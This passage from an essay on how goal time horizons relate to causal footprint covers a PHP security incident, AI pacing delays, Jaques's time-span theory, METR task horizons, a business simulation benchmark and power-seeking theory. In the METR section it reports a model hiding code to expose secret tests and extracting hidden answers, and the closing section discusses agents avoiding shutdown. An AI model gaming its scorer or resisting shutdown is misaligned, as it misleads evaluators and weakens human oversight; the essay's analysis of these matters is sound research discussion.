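| 2024 | A developer notices the first signs of one flaw. Nobody finds a way to exploit it, and work on a fix stalls for months. |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit. |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack. OpenAI reports the same underlying fault on the same day. |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' reference numbers leak online, two days before the planned release. |
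| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake and deletes it, but copies spread. |
| 21 October | The patches come out, a day early. |

The flaw that developers had left for two years became an emergency within twelve days of the start of an audit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, credits the working exploits to a new group of researchers who had some help from AI.

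The maintainers then kept the flaws secret while they wrote a fix and passed it to the largest web hosts. The safety of a fixed wait like this depends on how quickly someone else could find the same flaws. Two reports on one day suggest that in August this could happen very quickly. However, the reports may not have been wholly independent, since Calif was working within a programme that OpenAI runs, so both were looking hard at the same software at the same time. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) gives better evidence, reporting that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. Whittaker thinks that those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

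Once the flaw was no longer secret, hours mattered, and people did the slowest steps. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that the Foundation brought the release forward by only a day because distributors were still packaging the fix, and an immediate release would have left many users with no easy way to install it. InfoQ reports that website operators spent release day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had worked. AI helps the security team sort incoming reports, but the Foundation states that a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

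The owner of a small shop wanted its website to stay up until the weekend, and that week the causal footprint of this goal included a forum post by a stranger.

By 30 October there had been no wave of mass attacks, although many servers still lacked the patch. Whittaker credits the months of secrecy, which had largely held, and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. On 19 November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including a gap left by the October repair (Arghire 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). In December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The case is good evidence that AI can shorten the time it takes to find a flaw, but much weaker evidence that attackers now act faster than defenders, because here the defenders mostly acted first.

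### Cheaper reactions

Rounds can also get shorter because reacting gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. The average rate would give a fall of about 47-fold.

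Suppose a wholesaler can afford to have an AI system study its rivals' prices and stock once a month. If the cost of each study falls 13-fold a year, the same money pays for 13 studies a month after one year and 169 after two, or between five and six a day. The wholesaler would then notice a rival's changes within a few hours instead of a month.

This is an upper limit on the speedup. Epoch's estimate concerns test questions, and a wholesaler that knows more may still need a manager's approval to change an order. It may also decide that five studies a day are worth no more than one. But whether anyone reacts often depends on the cost, so falling costs may add new links to a network as well as shorten the rounds on old ones.

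### What a fixed wait delays

If rounds get shorter, one response is to add delays. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced two, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

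The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, put these measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the results, which are medians with wide uncertainty around them:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, with research continuing | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
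| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |

Six weeks is 42 days, so only about a sixteenth of the delay remains. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that fraction. Most of the delay disappears because research continues while pretraining is on hold. Researchers keep improving their methods and running experiments, presumably on some of the computers that the training run would have occupied, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learned. Delaying one step delays the result by the full amount only if all the other work has to wait for it.

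In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) give a similar explanation for the limited effect of waiting periods. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) While a company waits to use its new model, it continues research with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly behind. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days loses w × (1 − 1/s) days of progress at the new speed. For a 60-day wait, that is 30 days if the new model doubles the pace of research, but only 5.5 days if it adds 10%.

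Repeated waits add up, so a 14-day wait for every model slows progress more than a single six-week delay. The total delay is still shorter than the waits combined. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, a reply to Amodei, Häggström (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that reaching a critical level of ability will take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would cause an 84-day delay if research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock get 37 days, though their calculation doesn't assume six generations.

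As development cycles get shorter, a thirty-day deadline becomes less restrictive because more cycles fit into it, while a 14-day waiting period takes up a larger share of each one. The wait is about an eighth of the cycle if a company produces a new model every four months, and two thirds if it produces one every three weeks. A fixed wait may therefore hold a company back most when progress is fastest, as long as each new model is much better than the last. If shorter cycles bring smaller improvements, the old model is nearly as good and waiting makes little difference.

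These figures concern when certain abilities arrive. They don't measure safety, including how much a security team can fix in six weeks or whether a 14-day wait would let testers find a fault they would otherwise have found too late. The estimate of 2 to 3 days is a reason not to rely on postponing one training run to gain time, but it doesn't mean waiting periods are useless in general. Lifland finds them promising and would like longer ones. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent evidence.

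### What does not speed up

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), forecast that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, because the research capacity of AI systems is growing much faster than that of people. If everything sped up tenfold, thirty days would hold as much change as 300 days do now. A three-day round would take about seven hours, and every thirty-day deadline would be like the vote in the fast town.

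But not everything will speed up tenfold, and the formula at the start of this section assumed that all rounds take the same time. An effect can reach an outcome by the deadline only if the delays along its path add up to no more than the time available. A path of ten links with a delay of three days each just fits into thirty days. If nine of the links shorten to seven hours and one stays at three days, the effect arrives in under six days. If the tenth link is instead a planning decision that takes sixty days, the effect misses the thirty-day deadline however fast the other nine become.

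Many other links are like the planning decision. A trial of whether a drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years, even if AI designed the drug in an afternoon. Engineers usually test the strength of concrete 28 days after pouring it. Germany's noon rule for petrol prices took only about four weeks to pass, but a station changing its prices 20 times a day would have changed them more than 500 times in that period.

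The same goes for the equipment that AI depends on. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres' electricity use will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. It lists delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on that growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and some will never be built. These limits are also a reason to doubt that overall progress will speed up as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast.

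The footprint of a goal with a fixed deadline would therefore grow mainly in fast-moving systems. A thirty-day deadline would still exclude new power lines, trial results and most laws, but it would no longer exclude much of what happens in software, prices or public opinion.

The wider footprint of short-term goals in fast-moving systems is awkward because many of the things that restrain people are slow. Courts, regulators and repair crews tend to respond after the fact. Someone who wanted only a profit within the month could have far more prices, accounts and opinions worth influencing, while the investigation still came well after the month ended, as it did in 2010.

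Slow processes sometimes matter to short-term goals because people anticipate their results. If a grid operator announces that it will build a power line by 2031, the price of land along the route can change the same afternoon, so a speculator with a one-day horizon may have good reason to care about a pylon that won't be built for years.

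## Time span and responsibility in organisations

Most employees, unlike speculators, have a manager who decides how long they can wait for a result. In large organisations, the people with the longest deadlines usually also have the most responsibility, which looks like evidence that distant goals involve more of the world. The Canadian psychoanalyst Elliott Jaques spent decades studying this pattern. He measured a job by its *time span of discretion*, the length of the longest task that someone in the job must carry out on their own judgement before a superior can tell whether they did it well.

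Discretion here means whatever the instructions leave open. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Crossman and Baker, 1969), a critical test of the method done for the US Office of Naval Research, describes a foreman who sends a new operator to buy a wrench. The foreman can specify the size, the price and the shop, and can check all three when the operator gets back. But no instruction can settle how to balance speed against care over months of work, and poor judgement there shows only as small shortfalls add up.

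### Interviewing the manager

To measure a role's time span, an analyst interviews the manager who assigns the work. Managers tend to begin with duties such as "to sell our product", which have no end date. The analyst keeps asking until the manager has restated each duty as a task with an objective and a deadline, such as training a certain number of operators to a certain standard within a year. The time span is the length of the longest task.

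For work without a deadline, Jaques's original method measures time span by how long slightly substandard work could go on before the manager noticed. In one of his examples, a manager can't say how many invoices a clerk should check each day, so the analyst suggests numbers until the manager settles on 30 to 35. A clerk who checks 28 or 29 a day will be about 15 invoices behind after two working weeks, which the manager may just notice. The manager needs up to another two weeks to be sure, so the time span is about four weeks.

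Of the lengths of time discussed so far, this is closest to the evaluation horizon. It differs from a run length because a manager can check in every day without ending it, and from a task length because a five-year project may need only a few hours of work a month.

Jaques sorted jobs into levels by time span. The table follows the strategy+business profile *Elliott Jaques Levels With You*, which also gives the pay he thought people at each level would consider fair.

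| Level | Time span | Typical jobs | Fair pay, as a multiple of level I |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 day to 3 months | Machine operator, sales clerk, police officer | 1 |
| II | 3 months to 1 year | Foreman, police lieutenant | 1.5 |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Department head, police captain | 3 |
| IV | 2 to 5 years | Plant manager | 6 |
| V | 5 to 10 years | Chief executive of a company with 5,000 employees | 12 |
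| VI | 10 to 20 years | Chief executive of a company with 20,000 employees | 24 |
| VII | 20 to 50 years | Chief executive of most of the 500 largest American companies | 48 |
| VIII | 50 to 100 years | Chief executive of General Electric or General Motors | 96 |

Jaques believed he had discovered these boundaries, not invented them. *Role Complexity and Task Complexity* compares his levels to layers of rock, with real breaks between them.

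### What people think their jobs are worth

The idea came out of pay disputes at Glacier Metal, a British manufacturer where Jaques began work in the late 1940s. Three shop stewards pointed out that the higher someone's rank, the longer the period their pay covered, from an hourly wage for operators to an annual salary for executives. Jaques then found that people with similar time spans agreed on what their work was worth, whatever they earned. Among three such employees, one earning $80,000 smiled knowingly about the salary, one earning $60,000 thought it was about right, and one earning $48,000 complained. Jaques called the agreed amount *felt-fair pay*.

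Richardson (1971), in *Fair Pay and Work*, tested the idea at the Honeywell Corporation and found a correlation of 0.86 between time span and felt-fair pay. (A correlation of 1 means that two things lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) Craddock (2014), in *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography*, an advocate's guide to research on Jaques's theory, lists this result with several others:

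| Group | People | Correlation of time span with felt-fair pay |
|---|---|---|
| Glacier, from hourly workers to general manager | 70 | 0.90 |
| Ten other British organisations, mostly several levels | 125 | 0.84 |
| Middle managers at Honeywell | 180 | 0.86 |
| Scientists and engineers at two US Navy research sites | 108 | 0.90 |
| Academic librarians | 40 | 0.84 |
| Employees below management in eight British firms | 185 | 0.32 |
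| One British firm, nearly all below management | 46 | 0.38 |

When a sample covers several levels, time span accounts for about three quarters of the variation in felt-fair pay. Among people below management, it accounts for less than a sixth. Part of this drop occurs because their jobs differ less in time span, so other influences on people's idea of fair pay account for a larger share of the variation.

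But people at the bottom also seem to disagree more about what is fair. Laner and colleagues found the widest scatter at that level in graphs drawn by Jaques's collaborators. They suspected that wage earners expect pay for effort, qualifications and experience as well as judgement. Jaques had claimed that people doing equal work would agree on fair pay to within 5%, but Craddock cites a study of 167 keypunch operators whose answers had a standard deviation of almost 13%.

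The strength of the correlation also depends on the statistical method. Reanalysis of largely the same British data gave 0.59 with one method and 0.97 with another. Craddock suspects that the analysis behind the lower figure counted some jobs twice.

### Goodman's managers and other objections

In the 1960s Paul Goodman examined Jaques's concept in a study of 141 managers, from foremen to a general manager. He measured how much they valued the future over the present and how far ahead they thought, rather than the length of their assignments. The two measures had correlations of only 0.10 and 0.20 with the managers' position on the organisation chart.

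Craddock replies that Goodman also tried Jaques's own definition of levels, which raised the correlations to 0.75 and 0.91, and that he played these results down. Craddock also says that Goodman abandoned his negative findings in 1973. But Goodman's measures describe how managers think, not what their jobs require, so the high correlations are no better a test of time span than the low ones. Craddock nevertheless includes them in an average of 0.87 for studies of time span and rank.

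Laner and colleagues tried the method in factories around San Francisco and had more practical objections. They judged that a time span is accurate to within about 20% at best. Different analysts sometimes got different answers for the same job, especially at the lower levels. The result also depends on a single task, which is easy to miss. Jaques described a plant manager with tasks of two, three and five years, all concerned with planning and new equipment. In their own interviews, Laner and colleagues found that the tasks of running a plant never took longer than a year and a half. An analyst who heard only about these running tasks would put the plant manager's time span 70% too low, and would place the job at level III instead of on the border between IV and V.

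Workers at Glacier refused to let the method set their wages, even as a trial. Laner and colleagues still thought it valuable for managers, since nobody had another way to measure their responsibility.

Another difficulty is that time span, rank and pay rise together. In three studies of the Canadian forces, the correlation between time span and rank was 0.96 at an air base, 0.84 in the army and 0.74 in the navy. In a study of 29 supervisors and workers, time span had a correlation of 0.96 with actual pay. Employees know roughly what people of their rank earn, so their sense of fair pay may reflect the going rate. *Level of work and felt fair pay* (Carraher and Chait, 1999) reports that, among 152 public employees, level of work predicted actual pay and felt-fair pay was stable over three months. Both findings fit Jaques's theory, but they also fit the simpler going-rate explanation.

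Jaques's defenders say that critics often misunderstood the theory or measured the wrong thing. The defenders were sometimes right, as with Goodman. But when a thesis on 62 American school administrators found a correlation of only 0.31, Craddock suggested that its author had misunderstood time span, misapplied the method or come across a truly chaotic organisation. Explanations like these can be offered after any low result, so no low result could count against the theory.

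Much of the later evidence is also not public. Craddock counts 134 doctoral theses on the theory, but consultancies sell the method and many of their clients keep the results private. Dutch companies did studies for their own use in the 1960s, and many South African firms that use the method have never discussed it publicly. Craddock still listed a 2000 analysis of 3,848 people assessed by Bioss, a consultancy with roots in Jaques's own group, as unpublished in 2014. Companies that tried the method and dropped it have little reason to report that they did.

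Some researchers avoid time span because it is hard to measure. For *Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners in Finland and Latvia*, Carraher and Carraher (2005) surveyed 392 owners and found that those who earned at least 90% of what they thought they deserved were much happier with their pay. This supports Jaques's idea of fairness, but the owners' answers don't show how long their tasks took.

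### Long jobs and wide jobs

Jaques thought longer tasks are more complex because they involve more variables, which change faster and are more tangled together. This is close to the claim that a longer horizon widens the causal footprint. If true, it could explain why people with longer time spans tend to be in charge of more.

However, the way organisations work would produce the same pattern even if longer tasks didn't involve more causes. Suppose three shop managers each have a year to refit their shop, and an area manager answers for all three. The area manager's longest task lasts at least a year, and the area manager is responsible for three shops instead of one. Because a boss answers for everything that subordinates do, time span can't fall and breadth has to rise at each step up the hierarchy. In Jaques's ideal organisation the match is deliberate, since each boss works exactly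 one level above the people who report to them.

The plant manager shows that the two can differ even within one job. Running the plant involves every worker, supplier and customer, but its longest tasks take a year and a half. Installing a new machine may take five years and involve far fewer people. (Whether the machine pays for itself still depends on what customers want by then.)

Edward Crossman, one of the researchers in the San Francisco study, proposed measuring responsibility by the total resources that a person can commit before a manager checks how well they are using them. This measure can compare jobs in which a longer time span doesn't come with more resources. Suppose an archivist has £40,000 a year to conserve a collection, and the archive will judge the work after ten years. A currency trader has £50 million to invest and has to close every position by the evening. The archivist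 can commit £400,000 before anyone checks, and the trader can commit 125 times as much. By time span, though, the archivist is on the border between levels V and VI, while the trader is at level I with the sales clerks, whose pay few traders would consider fair for their own work.

The trader's result also has a much wider material footprint than the archivist's. A speech by a central banker in Tokyo can change the trader's result within seconds, while the archivist's result depends mostly on damp, fire, insects and next year's budget.

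An ambulance dispatcher's work also has a short time span and wide effects. Each call takes minutes, but sending an ambulance to one street leaves others with less cover. The dispatcher's manager assigns a general responsibility to answer calls, not each call individually, so an analyst has to work out the tasks from that responsibility. Jaques's handbook warns that measurements go wrong when analysts confuse tasks with general responsibilities. The GO Society, an association that promotes his ideas, uses the passage in its slides.

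Like the archivist, a forester has a long horizon and a narrow responsibility, in this case a single wood. But whether an oak planted today will be worth felling in 120 years depends on the climate, new tree diseases and the demand for timber, and the forester is in charge of very little of this. The responsibilities that come with a job, which are what rank measures, are therefore a poor guide to the footprint of the job's goal.

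Jaques's own theory also suggests a common cause. He thought people are born with different capacities for complexity, which largely determine how far ahead they can work. If organisations promote people with more of this capacity, or simply people they trust, those people will get both longer tasks and more to run, even if neither leads to the other. These studies support at most an association between horizon and scope in human jobs, and its cause is undetermined. To find the cause, someone would have to lengthen people's horizons without changing what they are in charge of.

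Police lieutenants in Oakland, California, used to be responsible for what happened during a single eight-hour shift. With advice from one of Jaques's associates, the department made each of them responsible for one neighbourhood around the clock, and drew the neighbourhoods smaller than usual. The lieutenants then had more to attend to, but within a smaller area. One captain told strategy+business that lieutenants now knew which residents wanted help with a run-down street corner or with drug dealers, which only captains had known before. Recorded crime in the area fell by 25%, though it might have fallen anyway.

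## What the growing length of AI tasks measures

The tasks that AI systems can complete get longer every few months, and the longest in METR's measurements now take a skilled person several days. If longer tasks had wider causal footprints, AI agents would be getting involved in more of the world with each new model. Whether this is happening depends on what METR means by length.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

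METR's method, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also set out and reanalyse, goes as follows:

1. METR collects tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a way to score the result automatically.
2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in two hours and eight hours make a four-hour task.
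3. The AI model attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success and t is the task's length, the curve is log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. A higher α means more success at every length, and β sets how much the odds of success fall each time the length doubles.
5. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(α/β).

Suppose a model's horizon is 27 hours and its odds of success halve each time the length doubles (β is then about 0.69).

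| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 27 hours | Even | 50% |
| 54 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The slope is invented, and METR publishes no 99% figures because accurate ones would need many more tasks. But the table shows why such a model can't be relied on to finish three days of work.

### The figures and how far to trust them

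Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Between 2019 and 2025, they doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, because successful times alone understate the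 difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

Long tasks are the hardest to time. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few valid human times and used an expert's figure instead. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this happens more often with long tasks. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In May METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The harder tasks from November extend that range.

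Multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length makes little difference to how hard it is for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

### A long task can be a sealed puzzle

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that a person and a model start with the same information. That makes the comparison fair, but it also limits what the result can depend on. For example, making a slow program run ten times as fast without changing its output might take a person 27 hours because each repair exposes another bottleneck. The score still arrives seconds after submission, and no customer, rival or regulator can affect it. As in the petrol station's diagram, only a limited number of variables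 affect the result.

| Work | Time a skilled person needs | When the result is known | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program in a sealed test | 27 hours | Seconds after submission | The program, the test machine, the scorer |
| Setting a petrol station's weekend prices | 10 minutes | Monday morning | The rival's prices, the weather, the traffic |
| Redesigning a shop's checkout page, judged by tests | 4 hours | Seconds after submission | The code and the tests |
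| The same redesign, judged by sales | 4 hours | Three months later | Customers, rivals, the season |

The last two rows describe the same work. Changing how someone judges it lengthens the evaluation horizon and widens the footprint, but the task length stays at four hours.

Even in a sealed task, an agent might gain by influencing the scorer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. The scorer had always been in the footprint of the goal "get a good score", and a more capable model found a way to use it without any change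 in the goal's time horizon.

METR's choice of tasks may also hide a link between length and breadth. A person's three-month project usually involves colleagues, customers and instructions that change halfway, so it can't be included in a set of self-contained tasks. The long tasks that can be included are unusually narrow for their length. METR warns that most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can score, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

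Other evidence suggests that progress is less even outside the checkable tasks. Epoch AI found faster improvement on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily verify answers and so reward models for them in training. In the November study, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

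*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work with METR-style horizons for the same models. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam estimated them from a different index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

Researchers would need different measurements to find out whether agents' footprints are widening. They could judge a software change by the faults users report six months after its release, or an agent's sales work by how many customers renew. Better still, they could have one agent run the same shop with the same tools twice, to be judged after a week in one run and after a year in the other, and record what it looks at and whom it tries to influence each time.

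### How failures grow with length

Researchers who study long tasks often count steps instead of hours. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's horizon as the fewest actions that could complete it. Buying wireless headphones online for under $200 has a horizon of eight. The paper lengthens tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several independent tasks together. METR wouldn't count joined tasks as longer, and neither method changes the time at which the result is known.

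Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% and 500 steps less than 1%. To have an even chance of completing n steps, it needs an error rate of about 0.69 ÷ n per step, so doubling the number of steps requires halving the error rate.

This can't be the whole explanation, because it would make failure a matter of luck on each attempt. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in particular tasks. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which is easier when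 a test fails immediately than when a customer quietly leaves a month later.

Wang and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, faulty planning and forgotten instructions came to dominate the failures. In one example of faulty planning, an agent deletes a database backup before it has finished moving the data. An AI model classified the failures, and the researchers compared its classifications with people's on 40 runs. The tested models are more than a generation old, so the types of failure are probably a better guide to current systems than the task lengths at which they appeared.

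*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that a single pass or fail result becomes less informative as tasks lengthen. If a system fails after 500 steps, researchers can't tell from that result which step caused the failure. Developers therefore increasingly score intermediate steps, in training as well as in tests. If a system learns to care only about those scores, its evaluation horizon may be a single step, even in a task that takes days.

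### A simulated company

Some tests do make the result depend on customers and competitors. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), built at Princeton, an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds at the end. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large clients. The agent can't see the preferences of the 26 customer groups, and a bad reputation in one group can spread to others.

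Sixteen models each had three attempts. The table gives the four with the best results, and the program they were up against.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3, on day 385 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3, around day 190 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3, on day 134 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | None |
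| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | – |

Only the first three models ever finished with more money than they started with, and none beat the rule-based program. That program uses no language model. It keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. The comparison favors the program somewhat, because Chen and colleagues tried different settings for it and kept the best, while each agent had no earlier experience of the company. The researchers estimate very roughly that the most anyone could earn is $2.2 billion, so the program is also far from playing well. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may already have overtaken it.

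The better agents seem to have found more dependence they could use. Chen and colleagues asked each agent every week to forecast its cash four weeks ahead, and in the opening weeks Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weaker models. Fable 5 also spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors copy more slowly. Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt by day 59 in all its runs, spent 11% of its development money that way.

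The simulation ends after day 500, so customers have no value beyond that point, and this affects what is worth doing. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base dwindle to nothing by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, an outcome a real owner would hate.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and no model finished above its starting cash. They conclude that current models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. Another possible reason is that 50 days is too short to recover spending on advertising and research, which a company pays for immediately but which may not bring in revenue until weeks later. The 50-day version is close to the experiment of changing only the date of judgement, but its published result is the agents' cash, not what they attended to.

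In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues weakened or removed the competitor, using only Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Normally, when the company improves its product, the competitor raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement, on top of increases that happen anyway. The task became much easier without a competitor, so the competitor's responses strongly affected the result, as a rival's did for the petrol station once the horizon exceeded the response lag.

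All of this happens inside a simulator, so the footprint can't extend past what its designers put in, however long the horizon. Vending-Bench, an earlier test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, involves narrower decisions and a more stable market. A language model plays the supplier and may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe, a weakness that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid.

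Real customers are harder to satisfy with promises, but they can exploit an agent too. In 2025 Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into discounts and partly because it sold some goods below cost. That model is now very old, so the loss is a poor guide to what current models would earn. But the shop's profit depended on what its customers thought of trying, which is hard to simulate.

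### From code to downloads

The effect of AI on software shows what happens when the measure moves further from the work itself. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Part of the drop from 180% to 30% could arise because writing code is only some of the work behind a release. Suppose it is 36% of the work, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and dealing with users. If AI makes only the writing faster, by 2.8 times, the whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of the time, which allows 30% more releases. Even if the writing took no time, there would be only 56% more. However, the 36% is chosen to fit, and there are other possible explanations.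 Developers may have started with their most useful ideas, so that the extra code goes into projects that are less urgent to release. More activity may also not mean more finished work, if an agent writes something three times before it is right.

Downloads depend on people outside the team. If users have a fixed amount of time for new software, a 30% increase in releases will leave total downloads unchanged, and each release will get 23% fewer on average. A developer who wants more downloads has to consider advertising, app-store rankings and the releases of rivals, many of whom now have the same AI tools.

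So as the measure moves from code to releases to downloads, the footprint widens, and AI that writes code faster improves a smaller share of the things that affect the result. Downloads may also lag because people need time to find the new software and give up what they already use. As with households' response to cheaper electricity, the full response may take years, so downloads could still catch up after a count taken in the first year or two.

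## Limiting an AI system's horizon in order to confine it

A developer who wants downloads has to think about advertising and rivals, but one who only wants the code to pass tonight's tests does not. Some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by giving them similarly short-term goals. Suppose a system's goal ends at six o'clock. Money, allies or control that it could only use after six are then worth nothing to it, so it has no reason to seek them.

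Limiting an AI system's horizon restricts what it has reason to do, but its actions still have effects beyond that horizon. The forestry agent's planting plan shapes the hillside whether or not the agent's goal includes the trees.

### Discounting and power

The best-known formal results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper treats a goal as a set of rewards attached to the states an agent can be in, and defines the power of a state as roughly how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there on, averaged over many possible goals. It proves that in many environments, for most goals, it is better to keep options open. A switched-off agent has only one option, so for most goals it is better to stay on.

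In a small example, an agent must choose between being switched off permanently and walking through a corridor to four rooms, where it can stay forever in the one with the highest reward. Each place, including "off", has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, which the agent collects every round it spends there. With a discount factor of γ, the corridor's reward has a weight of 1 − γ and the chosen room's has a weight of γ. The corridor's reward averages 0.5 and the best of four rooms averages 0.8, so this route is worth 0.5 + 0.3γ on average. The chance that "off" is better is one minus this average, or 0.5 − 0.3γ.

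| Discount factor γ | Chance that "off" is the best choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 23% |
| Close to 1 | 20% |

An agent with a γ of 0 compares "off" only with the corridor, so it has no tendency to avoid or accept the switch. Turner and colleagues describe a tie of this kind in their example. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that optimal agents become greedy when γ is close enough to 0, meaning that they choose the highest reward at the next step. The theorems hold for every discount factor, but they establish only that *at least* as many goals favour the larger set of options, which allows for a tie. The most alarming idea in the original paper, that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense, is a conjecture about γ close to 1.

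In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such counts tell us much about real systems. He points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that training doesn't assign goals at random. He also imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had a hundred states in the fork example, an agent with γ close to 1 would prefer it 100 times out of 104. Either designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. If it is right, the 50% and 20% in the table give little reason for either reassurance or worry, and the case for short horizons rests on the simpler point that a reward with no weight can't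 motivate an agent.

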